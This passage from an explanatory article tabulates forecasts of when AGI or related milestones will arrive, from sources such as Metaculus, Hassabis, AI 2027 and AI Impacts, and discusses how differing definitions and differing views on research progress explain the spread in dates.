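| GESDA (undated) | More modalities open a path to AGI | No, specialists remain | 10-year horizon, probably the early 2030s |
| *State of AI Report* (October 2026) | "AGI", undefined | Not stated | 2027 |
| Hassabis (second half of 2026) | The full cognitive range of the human brain | Yes | 2028–2029 |
| Legg (November 2026) | AGI, no definition reported | Not stated | 65% by 2028 |
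| Metaculus (July 2026) | Four tests of language, common sense, maths and a game | Yes | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | Four harder tests, including robot assembly | Yes | October 2032 |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Superhuman coder, then superintelligence | Not for the coder | March 2027, then the end of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | An automated coder at an AI laboratory | No | 2028 |
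| OpenAI (September 2026) | An automated AI researcher | No | March 2028 (a target) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts (spring 2026) | Better than top professionals at 90% of non-physical work | Not stated | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No, different machines could do different tasks | 2047 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | No | 2116 |

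Much of the spread in forecast dates comes from differing definitions. The two Metaculus medians, taken on the same day, are four years apart, apparently mostly because one question includes a robot. Several of the earliest dates are for coding or research inside an AI company, and a company could automate its own programming without having a system that could run a school.

Differing standards don't account for all of the gap between the forecasts. Hassabis's standard is at least as broad as the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet his date is about twenty years earlier. He and the median expert on that panel seem to disagree about what will happen, particularly how quickly researchers will solve memory and continual learning, and how much AI will speed up that work.

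Most of the thresholds in the table compare AI with people, and none requires a general system to match Stockfish at chess or AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. A system could meet Hassabis's definition in 2029 and still need to call both as tools.
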